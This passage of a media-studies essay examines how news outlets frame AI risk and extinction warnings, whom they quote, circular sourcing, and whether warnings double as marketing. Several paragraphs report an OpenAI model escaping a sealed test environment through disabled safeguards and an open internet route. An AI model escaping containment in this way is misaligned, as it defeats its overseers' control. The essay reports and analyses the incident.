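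The researchers suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East might explain some of this. A simpler possible explanation is that each country's figure mostly reflects one outlet. The *Daily Maverick* website supplied 148 of South Africa's 206 articles, and *The Jerusalem Post* supplied 190 of Israel's 266. The American and British figures are based on thousands of articles and are much more reliable.

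Of the seven categories, extinction falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which also covers chatbots that make mistakes and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. That category appeared in 20 percent of the American articles reporting a harm. Treating that as the share of stories about extinction would give nearly three times the figure in the 27-country study, purely because the category includes other problems.

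The team also compared US outlets by political leaning. Discrimination appeared more often in articles from right-wing outlets (36.1 percent) than in those from left-wing ones (24.9 percent), and the two groups focused on different victims. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's training data might skew its answers against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when facial recognition software identified her as a carjacking suspect. In Entman's terms, both sides agreed that AI treats people unfairly but disagreed about whom it wrongs and who is to blame.

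Outlets split similarly over safety. Left-wing outlets stressed that AI systems were unreliable, for instance that ChatGPT had only "crude guardrails". Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that might "annihilate" humankind, which fits their higher share of existential risk in the larger study.

These findings need care because right-wing outlets supplied only about 6 percent of the American articles, and three websites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, published about three-quarters of those. Most of the moderately right-wing group's articles came from the business magazines *Forbes* and *Fortune*, which probably explains why that group wrote about socioeconomic harm more than any other. Studies do not always find a political divide. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones stressed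 ethics, but they contrast it with later work by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins, who found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. Political positions on AI also change quickly. By September 2026 The Daily Wire, a prominent conservative outlet, was attacking Coxon for giving the kind of warning that right-wing sites had printed more often than left-wing ones a few years before.

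### What changed when ChatGPT appeared

The counts above treat nearly three years as one period. The most detailed evidence of change over time is now historical and covers a single year. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the six months after it.

They used a method from linguistics called frame semantics. A semantic frame is much smaller than a frame in Entman's sense. It is the outline of a situation that a word calls to mind, along with the roles people and things play in it. The word "warning" calls up a situation with a speaker, who gives the warning, and a topic. In the headline "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the artists are the speaker and the use of the images is the topic. The researchers worked in five steps:

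1. They collected articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. After they had removed duplicates, 5,846 articles mentioned AI.
2. They extracted every sentence that mentioned AI, 49,120 in all.
3. A program trained on FrameNet, a database of semantic frames, labelled the frames in each sentence and the words that filled each role. It produced 420,155 labels.
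4. They calculated each frame's share of the labels before and after the launch.
5. They chose the frames connected with danger, and two people read 400 of the sentences containing them, half from each period, to see what the danger was.

The "Warning" frame's share rose to as much as three times its earlier level. The number of articles also rose more than sixfold, from 132 a month to 842, and the articles mentioned AI more often. As a result, readers of these sites could have come across roughly 20 times as many warnings in sentences about AI as half a year earlier. Some of that growth may come from the search method, because the team found articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

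The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose only from 37.7 to 44.8 percent after the launch. AI's role in the danger changed more. The two readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences they read from before the launch, and in about two-thirds of those from after it. In many of the earlier sentences, AI was neutral or even helpful, such as when it protected people from some other harm.

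Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this shift to specific abuses, such as more convincing email fraud and cheating in exams. But sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 percent of those the readers examined. These sentences do not explain how AI is dangerous.

This measure covers more than talk of extinction, since artists who object to AI-generated pictures count as giving a warning just as Geoffrey Hinton does. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, and its authors don't claim that it did. The second half of the year they studied included the open letter calling for a pause and Hinton's departure from Google, both of which would have led to many warnings in the news regardless of which chatbots people were using.

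### Inevitability and drama

João Magalhães and Rik Smit tested the common complaint that journalists hype AI by studying whole stories from *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, published from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the summary of their results in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the coverage showed fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also a good deal of tension and uncertainty about where the technology was going. In *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of elite American news media, Vicsek et al. likewise conclude that journalists help to balance biased narratives and put them in context.

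Magalhães and Smit found an outlook in all three newspapers that they call "open-ended technological inevitability", the view that AI is certain to transform people's lives but nobody knows whether for better or worse. This helps to explain how a newspaper can print hopeful and terrifying stories about AI in the same week without seeming to contradict itself, because journalists can take for granted in both that someone will build it, whether it cures cancer or kills everyone.

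A single phrase can imply that AI's development is inevitable. One article in the sample of Ryazanov and colleagues described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "riding the wave of ChatGPT, the bot his company unleashed on the world". The wave metaphor suggests a natural event that people cannot stop, though the rest of the phrase makes clear that a company chose to release the product. Most news language that implies inevitability is probably this casual, and a reporter could use it without holding any view about the future.

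AI hype also takes different forms in different places. *AI hype through an African lens* (2026) examines how online news in Africa presents AI as an economic and technological imperative, something a country must adopt to avoid being left behind. According to Dodds et al. in *AI hype in journalism*, such stories leave out the question of whether these futures should happen at all.

Magalhães concludes that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". He accepts that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance.

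He is right that a company benefits when its decisions seem inevitable. But the criticism doesn't separate a fact from a prediction. Reporters would mislead readers if they left out that AI is spreading quickly, while it is odd for them to assume without argument that no law or decision could change its course. Newspapers had also covered at least one proposal to stop, the March 2023 call for a six-month pause, before the study period ended. If Bennett's indexing hypothesis is right, the assumption of inevitability should have weakened since members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, because reporters can now attribute the idea of stopping to people with power.

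Magalhães and Smit also propose replacing "hype", meaning exaggerated promise, with "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over an outcome that is still open. They count journalists among the actors, because journalists become engaged in the stories they tell. The concept describes the coverage of 2026 better than "hype" does. But conflict is one of the oldest news values, so a researcher could find drama in the reporting of almost any public dispute. The concept would be more informative if someone compared AI with another new technology and found that coverage of one was more dramatic than coverage of the other.

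### Other recurring frames

Researchers and critics have described several narrower frames, and a single story often uses more than one. Their methods differ so much that it is hard to say which frame is most common.

**Nuclear weapons and climate change.** Magalhães and Smit found AI compared to nuclear weapons or climate change in all three of their newspapers. The best-known example is the 22-word statement of May 2023, which ranked extinction from AI with "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison gives readers a sense of scale and suggests a remedy, since people already know that governments sign treaties about bombs and emissions. It also makes the danger from AI seem more certain by associating it with dangers that people have observed. Nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities before the world began to argue about controlling them, and scientists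 have measured the warming of the climate for decades. There are arguments and laboratory results about extinction by AI, but no such record. Reporters can accurately quote the comparison as the signatories' belief, but adopting it in a headline means making a judgement about the evidence.

**Science fiction.** The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* notes that some newspapers have illustrated articles about AI with a still of a robot from the *Terminator* films. Many computer scientists complain in private about excessive coverage of "killer robots". Horvathova's dissertation for the London School of Economics examines how British news stories about AI as an existential risk draw on science fiction, and argues that the media help to build myths about technology.

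The same frame works equally well for mockery. When Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI Doomlord", it used the language of comic-book villains and made the warning sound like fantasy. Either way, readers get a poor idea of what the warnings are about. Evan Hubinger, for example, says he worries about software that improves itself, which would be hard to illustrate with a photograph. AI as Normal Technology's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, based on more than 50 articles from major publications, lists the overuse of robot pictures as a recurring fault in coverage, along with wording that implies AI tools act on their own.

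Some news stories frame AI as a race between companies or countries. One sentence that Ryazanov and colleagues collected repeats a *New York Times* report that Google's chief executive had declared a "code red" because ChatGPT threatened the company's main business, search. The language is alarmed, but the only party in danger is Google. In stories about a race between countries, the danger is that one's own side will lose, and safety rules can look like a handicap. The competitors in these stories depend on where the newsroom is. Dodds et al. report that German coverage sets "European values" against American and Chinese competition, while Chinese journalists tend to act as loyal facilitators of the state's AI strategy.

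Coxon also described a race, but used the frame to support the opposite remedy, that the competitors should stop. In such a story, it matters whether the reporter treats the race as a reason to hurry or as the source of the danger.

Some stories frame a warning as an insider's confession, in which a person with inside knowledge breaks with an employer and says what others there will not. The Next Web's headline on Coxon, "An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives", is an example. The frame was familiar long before 2026. In 18 percent of the "Warning" frames that Ryazanov and colleagues found, the term "AI" was part of the description of the speaker, as it would be in "AI expert". The frame gives readers a reason to listen, since insiders often know more. It also centres the story on the speaker's change of heart, so the argument for the prediction may get only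 a sentence or two.

**Corporate drama.** Some stories are about who runs the AI companies, who has fallen out with whom and who is winning. For example, the sentence about Altman riding the wave of ChatGPT also presents him as "the tech titan of the AI age". Such stories seem to have become more common after ChatGPT's launch, when the share of FrameNet's "Leadership" frame, which covers executives and politicians, rose noticeably.

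Unlike the inevitability frame, this one has the merit of showing that particular people make the decisions. But it can completely obscure a warning, as seems to have happened to Jan Leike's in 2024.

*Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) used computer analysis and close reading of English and Spanish news to identify six narratives, which partly match this list. The narratives "AI versus human" and "technology as business" overlap with science fiction and corporate drama, while those about surveillance and the politics of data have little to do with extinction.

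### Does talk of extinction dominate?

Some critics think that fear of extinction has taken over the coverage. The best known is Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic". The Reuters Institute credits her with documenting a tendency among some news media to follow the old newspaper rule that "if it bleeds, it leads". Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes the charge most bluntly. It argues that the public is getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story", in which AI will either save everyone or kill everyone. It says the coverage mostly tells the dark version and gives too little attention to the many possibilities in between.

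This is wrong as a claim about the share of stories, at least for English-language news between 2022 and 2024. Allaham and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the articles that reported any harm mentioned existential risk. Even if the true share were four times that, existential risk would still come behind legal and rights-related harms. The figures also give little support to Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's related fear that talk of apocalypse crowds out the harms AI does now. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles reporting a harm, nearly twice the share of existential risk. A count of articles cannot show how much of politicians' time extinction took up, which could be more than these figures suggest.

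To support the charge, Freethink quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, among others, on the "Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He later co-authored both of the multi-country studies. His remark is compatible with their results, because the article uses it to describe the first excited months after ChatGPT's launch, while the studies average coverage over nearly three years. Most of that period passed without a famous scientist resigning or a letter from a thousand experts. If extinction filled the news for three weeks in the spring of 2023 and then almost disappeared, the average would not show it.

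Weiss-Blatt's defenders can also reply that share is the wrong measure. A count weights a front-page story about the end of humanity the same as a short item about copyright on an inside page. It also ignores readership, so Coxon's first post on X would count as one item however many people read it.

News stories also frame AI through tone. A story about hospital software can carry a picture of a red-eyed robot, and a headline can convey dread without predicting any harm. *An Alien in the Newsroom* therefore scored its 1,682 headlines for anxiety, meaning how far they made AI look autonomous, opaque and independent of people. Roe and Perkins also looked only at headlines in their study of 671 British news items, a reasonable choice for studying prominence because more people see a headline than read the article.

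These replies are somewhat persuasive. The doubling of vague threats after ChatGPT's launch suggests that a general sense of menace spread further than the word "extinction" did. But prominence can also mislead in the other direction, because an article that mentions extinction once, to dismiss it, counts as much as one entirely about it. Magalhães and Smit also found tension and uncertainty, but not panic, in the three newspapers they studied. The charge is most plausible if it is narrowed to say that extinction has, for short periods and in prominent places, received far more attention than its share of the articles would suggest. Testing that would require a weekly count that also recorded where each story appeared.

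All of these samples end before September 2026. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends in May 2023, Magalhães and Smit's in September 2023, and those of both multi-country studies in October 2024. Even work published in 2026 covers an earlier period, because collecting, coding and publishing take time. *Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act*, a July 2026 study of Spanish newspapers, uses no articles published after 2024.

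The delay matters more for existential and environmental risks than for other categories. These two came last in the 27-country study, but they are the ones that had become major political stories by the autumn of 2026, existential risk through Coxon's warning and environmental risk through public anger about data centres. Their shares have very probably risen since the study. The 7.2 percent figure is a reasonable baseline for measuring the increase, but quoting it as a description of the news today would be a mistake.

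## Whom do reporters quote about AI risk?

Reporters who cover AI quote people from technology companies more than any other outside group. Researchers have found this in several countries, but how much more depends on what they count, and all the material they studied predates the warnings of September 2026. Extinction warnings also come from academics, former employees, campaigners and politicians, so figures for AI coverage in general may not hold for coverage of these warnings.

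### What researchers have counted

The best-known count, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), is now dated. It analysed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements or initiatives, including running shoes and brain preservation. Industry supplied 33 percent of the sources, nearly twice academia's share and six times the government's. Most of these industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

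According to the institute's summary, the 33 percent is a share of articles. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the study, describes it as a share of *unique sources* in a later essay for the Reuters Institute. If he is right, an executive quoted fifty times counted only once, and the figure may understate how often readers heard from the most famous executives. About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

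The industry's share was much larger in a count of one American newspaper. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The rest came from government, academia, civil society and elsewhere. Stories about companies will naturally mention people who work there, and 61 percent of the people mentioned worked in the industry, but its share of the people quoted was higher still.

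*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covered one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, over two years that ended 13 days before ChatGPT's launch. Eleven coders found 1,588 articles that interpreted AI in some way and recorded who put forward each interpretation. Journalists writing in their own voice accounted for 62.6 percent of the interpretations, business people for 13.4 percent, scientists for 11.5 percent, experts from outside science for 6.3 percent and politicians for 3.2 percent.

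Most of what these newspapers told readers about the meaning of AI therefore came from the articles' writers rather than from the people they quoted. An editor could balance the quotations and still publish a one-sided story.

Zai and colleagues also used a program to identify speakers, and the order changed. Politicians came first with 32.8 percent, and journalists fell to fourth with 14.6 percent. The program counted names that were the subject of a sentence, so it treated a president who signed an order the same as one who gave an opinion. The researchers conclude that it overestimated politicians. Large automated counts of "voices" in the news deserve suspicion for this reason.

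*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al.) examined 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and recorded whether each article cited at least one person of a given type.

| Study | Material | Share of what? | Companies | Academics and other outside experts | Government and politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
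| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, 2018 | Sources | 33% | About 17% (academics only) | 5–6% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–22 | Interpretations by anyone except journalists | 36% | 31% (scientists only) | 9% |
| *Disappointment or hype?* | Three US dailies, 2021–22 | Articles citing at least one such person | 75% | 64% | 17% |
| Barakat | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% | Part of the other 33% |

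People from companies rank first in every row, though the percentages in different rows measure different things. They led scientists only narrowly in the four-country study, and outside experts appeared in nearly two-thirds of the articles from the three American dailies. The phrase "dominated by industry" fairly describes the British coverage of 2018 and the *Times* coverage of 2024, but it overstates industry's role in the other two samples.

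### When only developers speak

Vicsek et al. also judged whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks. They then grouped the articles by whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product discussed.

| Whom the article cited | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
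| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The "invested" sources in Vicsek et al. included university researchers describing their own systems as well as company employees, and the researchers were just as inclined to praise what they had built. Quoting a professor to balance a chief executive therefore achieves little if the professor helped to develop the product.

The subject of a story can determine both its sources and its tone, so these figures don't prove that developers made the stories positive. An editor will send a reporter to the inventors for a piece about a promising invention and to the critics for a piece about a scandal.

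Some journalists supplied the missing criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake in AI, 38 percent in *The New York Times* still emphasised drawbacks, compared with 7 percent in *The Wall Street Journal*. When Vicsek et al. reread such articles, they found the journalists voicing their own negative opinions. That protects readers from a sales pitch, but quoting an outside expert would have done the same without stretching the objectivity norm.

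AI as Normal Technology gives an example of what a story loses when reporters don't call outside sources. In November 2021 the *Financial Times* ran an article about Sciolink, remote proctoring software that monitors students during exams. The article quoted almost nobody except the product's creators, although students, nonprofits and senators had objected loudly to such tools.

Nielsen argues that industry sources tend to lead the reporting on AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Besides the British study, he cites Canadian researchers who found AI covered mainly as business news, with "very few critical voices" in established media, and a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who found mostly positive evaluations of AI. He acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

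There is better evidence that industry is the most quoted source than that reporters are uncritical. Only a quarter of the articles in the three American dailies relied solely on people with a stake in AI. Magalhães and Smit also found that coverage in the three newspapers they studied was more critical than earlier scholars had assumed, according to the University of Manchester.

Nielsen's worry also applies, in a different form, when the developers themselves are alarmed. In 2021 and 2022, stories that quoted only developers were usually optimistic, and very few articles mentioned extinction. In September 2026, a reporter could write a terrifying story using only quotations from Anthropic's staff. That story would have the same fault as the Sciolink article, but a reader watching for hype might miss it because the story would contain no praise.

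### Why company people get the call

Dodds et al. report that journalists relied on government officials and administrators in earlier stories about automation, then turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant frame.

The evidence on whom reporters quote about AI risk probably comes from a narrow case, the coverage of automation in recycling plants. Shorey and Rodriguez (2025), in *Automating Essential Work*, searched for every American newspaper and magazine article on the subject from March 2014 to February 2024 and found 82. The articles used technology executives as sources only when AI arrived in the industry. At the same time, they went from describing the machines as efficient to describing them as accurate, and reported less on their failures. No article quoted a recycling sorter, although sorters prevent and correct those failures every day.

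Shorey and Rodriguez followed the same job in the same kind of plant for ten years, whereas most studies pool AI stories from many fields. This makes it more plausible that the arrival of AI changed whom reporters called, although a study of one industry cannot establish a rule for all AI news.

Companies have knowledge that reporters need. Barakat notes that firms such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have gathered much of the talent and resources for building generative AI. When a story is about an unreleased model, people outside the company may not have used it, so a reporter who wants a first-hand account may have to ask the company.

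Technology companies also control access, and a reporter who offends one can lose interviews and advance briefings to a competitor. Tomás Dodds, lead author of the editorial on AI hype, argues in an interview summarised by the Public Tech Media Lab that journalists easily get carried away by new technology because they fear falling behind and want to stay on good terms with the technology sector.

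Deadlines favour industry sources. A product launch has a set date, a spokesperson and a press release full of quotes, while a professor who could assess the product may not be available in time. Journalism.co.uk's *UK journalists too influenced by the tech industry* reports that the British study's lead author, J. Scott Brennen, urged newsrooms to avoid "canned" quotes from press releases and quotes taken from other news articles. Brennen also pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter new to AI may not know which outside expert to call.

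Bennett's theory that reporters follow the range of official debate has a harder time explaining politicians' low share of quotes. A likely reason for the low share is that there was little official debate about AI to follow. Zai and colleagues say that events drove the coverage, with no election or parliamentary process to set its agenda, and companies produced many of those events. Members of Congress have introduced bills and held hearings since September 2026, so Bennett's theory would predict that politicians now make up a larger share of the sources quoted.

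A well-known executive can also make news just by predicting something. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, Ed Zitron, a fierce critic of the AI industry, complains about an Axios report of a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Zitron objects that Axios published the forecast even though Amodei offered no data. He goes too far when he questions the intelligence of anyone who quotes it, since it is news when the head of a leading AI company holds such a view. But reporters should ask what the forecast is based on and include the answer, or the lack of one, in the same article.

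### Who gives the extinction warnings

None of these counts isolates warnings of extinction. The closest is a frame that Zai and colleagues call "boon and bane", which covers both the belief that AI will solve almost everything and the belief that it will overpower humanity. In both the human and the computer coding, this frame tended to appear alongside scientists. Even before ChatGPT, then, the most extreme claims about AI in these newspapers were associated with scientists at least as much as with business sources.

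The best-known warnings since 2023 have come from people with different kinds of knowledge. Executives such as Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis know their companies' plans and see results before the public does, but they also have the largest financial interests. Current staff, such as Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks at Anthropic, work directly with the systems and can describe what their colleagues think, but they depend on the employer they are describing.

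Former staff can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon, Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma all gave their warnings as they left, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, still appears in the press regularly. However, someone who left a laboratory a year ago has not seen the models it is training now, so reporters should tell readers when the person left. In the three American dailies, 56 percent of articles citing former employees leaned towards AI's costs and 31 percent towards its benefits, but not every critical former employee fears extinction. Vicsek et al. give the example of Timnit Gebru, whose dispute with Google concerned how it used the technology.

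Academics such as Yoshua Bengio can judge the arguments without a company's permission, but they usually have less access to unreleased models. Safety nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, organise open letters and offer people for interviews. They promote the views of worried outsiders much as a press office promotes a company's, and reporters should treat their material with the same care as a company's press releases. Politicians, such as Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, can turn a warning into law but have to rely on others for the technical arguments.

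These groups overlap, and a reporter's choice of label can change how a warning sounds. Geoffrey Hinton is a Nobel laureate, an academic and a former Google employee. Calling him a "Nobel laureate" suggests disinterested authority, while calling him a "former Google researcher" suggests inside information. Both labels are accurate, but a careful reporter covering his views on Google's conduct would use the second.

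### Who is heard less

Activists appeared in only eight of the 208 articles from the American dailies. In the *Times* sample, 3.5 percent of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat also found that the newspaper called company people "AI experts" but a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert", and that it tended to cast academics and nonprofit leaders as sceptics whatever they had said. One article attributed a warning about jobs, disinformation and elections to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any.

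Researchers who study AI's present harms have reason to feel crowded out by both the extinction debate and company publicity. A speaker on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that criticises claims about AI, complained that Sanders had mentioned data centres and labour at an event but focused on "doomerism", and that he had listened to people deep in AI research over those who evaluate actual harms.

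This complaint is about who gets quoted, and it can be true even though present harms get more coverage. Allaham and colleagues found that nearly twice as many articles mentioned discrimination as existential risk. But a reporter can cover a biased mortgage program by quoting the company and a regulator, without calling a researcher who studies such programs.

Workers who use the technology are almost absent too. Shorey and Rodriguez give the example of Amazon's cashierless shops, which the company reportedly ran with sensors and AI. Investigative journalists later revealed that thousands of workers in India were reviewing about 70 percent of the transactions on video. Those workers knew about limits of the system that its publicity left out.

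None of these counts has a separate category for technical sceptics, who doubt that AI is as capable or as hard to control as the warnings imply. A sceptic at Meta and a frightened researcher at Anthropic both count as "industry", although a story that quotes both covers a real disagreement. The numbers of industry and academic sources therefore don't reliably show how wide the debate about extinction is.

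In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) cites several people whom reporters could call. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell attributes an OpenAI model's escape from a sealed test environment to ordinary negligence. Engineers had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet, so in her view the company lacked proper security. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that a report OpenAI commissioned on the episode described AI "agents" as carrying out projects but never framed the companies as investigators with their own norms and ethics. Many reporters wrote that the model had "gone rogue". If they had also called Mitchell or someone like her, readers would have had a human cause to weigh against that phrase.

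### When several sources are really one

Circular sourcing means quoting sources who rely on one another as if they were independent. In the simplest case, which Brennen warned about, a reporter takes a quotation from another outlet's article. Three newspapers may then carry the same claim even though only one reporter spoke to the source.

The extinction debate produces a subtler version of this problem. Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are saying this, and he cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. A story that quotes Coxon, Hinton and Sanders therefore has two independent sources for the danger, not three, because Sanders's confidence comes from people like the other two. If a later story treats the senator's alarm as a sign that the experts must be right, its reasoning is circular.

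A reporter can test for this by asking whether the second source would still make the claim if the first withdrew it, and on what evidence. The answer depends on the claim:

- *Some of Anthropic's staff fear that AI will kill everyone.* Coxon, Hubinger and Marks pass the test, because each can report his own beliefs and what he has heard from colleagues.
- *An OpenAI model broke out of a test.* OpenAI's account and the report it commissioned are only partly independent, since the company chose and paid the investigators. Hugging Face, whose systems the model entered, would be a better second source.
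- *AI could kill everyone within a decade.* Nobody can have seen this, so the reporter has to compare reasons. Five researchers who accept the same argument show that it persuades researchers, but they have still offered only one argument.

A long list of signatures from a few companies is much weaker evidence about the future than its length suggests, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues can make similar errors. Suppose a thousand equally well-informed insiders estimate the chance of catastrophe, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The average of their estimates would be only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. (The equivalent number of independent estimates is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of people and *r* the correlation.) The 0.5 is invented, and nobody has measured the true figure.

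Critics of the warnings can rely on one another just as much. Gebru and Émile Torres together coined a term, discussed below, for the ideology they see behind the AI industry. A reporter who quotes both of them on that ideology's influence is not getting independent opinions.

### How far to trust insiders

Ball thinks journalists are wrong to treat industry experience as a reason to trust a commentator. His article's subheading states that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He criticizes interviewers for not pressing Coxon and Hubinger harder, though he doesn't accuse either of them of bad faith. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI model's escape, which anyone could have read about. Ball also says nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate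 of more than 10 percent.

He adds that expertise in AI does not carry over to other subjects. Hassabis, another Nobel laureate, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so, and Ball reports that drug developers despair at this. Cognitive scientists react similarly to Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness. A prediction of extinction also depends on matters outside computer science, such as how governments would respond and how an attack on people would physically work.

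The usual reply is that insiders know unreleased systems best. Axios made this argument in September 2026, saying that Coxon and his colleagues see models that the public has not seen. Insiders do know best what those models can do now, how often they disobey instructions and whether a company follows its own safety rules. Without insiders, the public would learn much of this late or never. Outsiders could debate the test escapes only because the companies had disclosed them.

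Ball is therefore wrong if he means that insiders are less reliable in general. He also weakens his case by insisting that OpenAI's model was never out of control because its operators could have switched it off "had they been paying attention". The operators were not paying attention, and people who warn about AI risk fear something close to that. But Ball is right about the CNN interview. Coxon's authority came from having worked inside two laboratories, and his answer did not draw on that experience.

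Interviewers could learn much about the basis for an insider's warning by asking, "What have you seen that the public hasn't?" An answer gives the reporter a lead to check. If the insider has no answer, or a confidentiality agreement prevents one, the insider is offering an argument that a well-informed outsider could judge equally well, and the reporter should call one.

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Émile Torres (2026) argues that reporters should ask about their sources' beliefs as well as their knowledge. Torres complains that major outlets keep giving a platform to Coxon, Kokotajlo, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner against superintelligence, without understanding the worldview they share. Torres and Gebru call this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According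 to Torres, its adherents hope that superintelligence will let humanity's "posthuman" successors colonise the universe, and this hope, more than profit, led people to found the major AI companies. Torres lists seven questions about the subject that, in Torres's view, every journalist covering AI should be able to answer.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is. Torres applies it both to the companies racing to build superintelligence and to Coxon and Soares, who want to stop them, so readers can't tell from it which side a source is on. Knowing where a belief came from also doesn't show whether it is true. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, so reporters should treat Torres's account of it as they would treat Coxon's account of Anthropic, as first-hand testimony about what people there believed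 and as opinion about where it will lead.

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Torres reads "potential" as the colonisation of space by posthumans, which may or may not be fair to everyone who uses the term. Either way, a source who gives a 20 percent chance of "existential catastrophe" may be including futures in which nobody dies, so reporters would do well to ask what the source meant before calling it a 20 percent chance of extinction.

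## Who gains from the warnings, and are readers told?

Everyone who speaks publicly about AI risk has something to gain or lose. AI companies need investors, campaigners need donations, and newsrooms need readers and sometimes take money from those companies or from the campaigners' funders. Reporters can find out about these interests much more easily than they can estimate the chance of extinction, and can usually explain them to readers in a sentence.

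### Is an extinction warning an advertisement?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote of his colleagues' fears, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answered in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. He argues that companies have spent enormous sums on a business that has yet to prove itself, so they must persuade people that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Saying that AI could end the species makes it sound that powerful, and if AI can do that, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". The timing made the suspicion reasonable, because Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in a share sale when Coxon posted, and OpenAI was considering a sale too.

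Serazio says the warnings work as a sales pitch "intentional or not". His argument can hold even if the people giving the warnings are sincere, but only if the warnings make investors pay more or customers buy more. His own research gives a reason to doubt this about customers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. When companies pay for a message, they apparently prefer to show everyday uses of AI, such as organising a book club. Serazio also calls AI "deeply unpopular", and telling people that a product might kill them seems unlikely to win them over. The argument is more plausible for investors, who may care more about how powerful a technology is than how pleasant it is.

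The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) makes a harsher accusation in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, arguing that the industry persuaded the press to panic and gains from it. He says the talk of doom exaggerates what the software can do, prepares the ground for laws that protect big companies, distances executives from their own bad decisions and distracts the public from other problems. Bode thinks it suits news organisations as well, because they can chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also blames the companies, which he says have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. But he adds that the companies now seem to believe the myth themselves, which is closer to Serazio's view than to Bode's.

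Bode shows that the companies could benefit from alarm. That is a good reason to investigate whether they encouraged it, but not evidence that they did. Even proof that they had an interest in the warning would not settle whether it was right. Makers of smoke alarms profit from warnings about house fires, but house fires are still a real danger.

### What Coxon stood to gain

Bode writes that Coxon spoke out "long after he'd made a small fortune", but gives no figure. Coxon had been at Anthropic for about four months and gave up shares that would have become his two months later. Gizmodo reported that he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value. But he had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and told Axios that he still held equity there. Gizmodo's article did not mention that equity.

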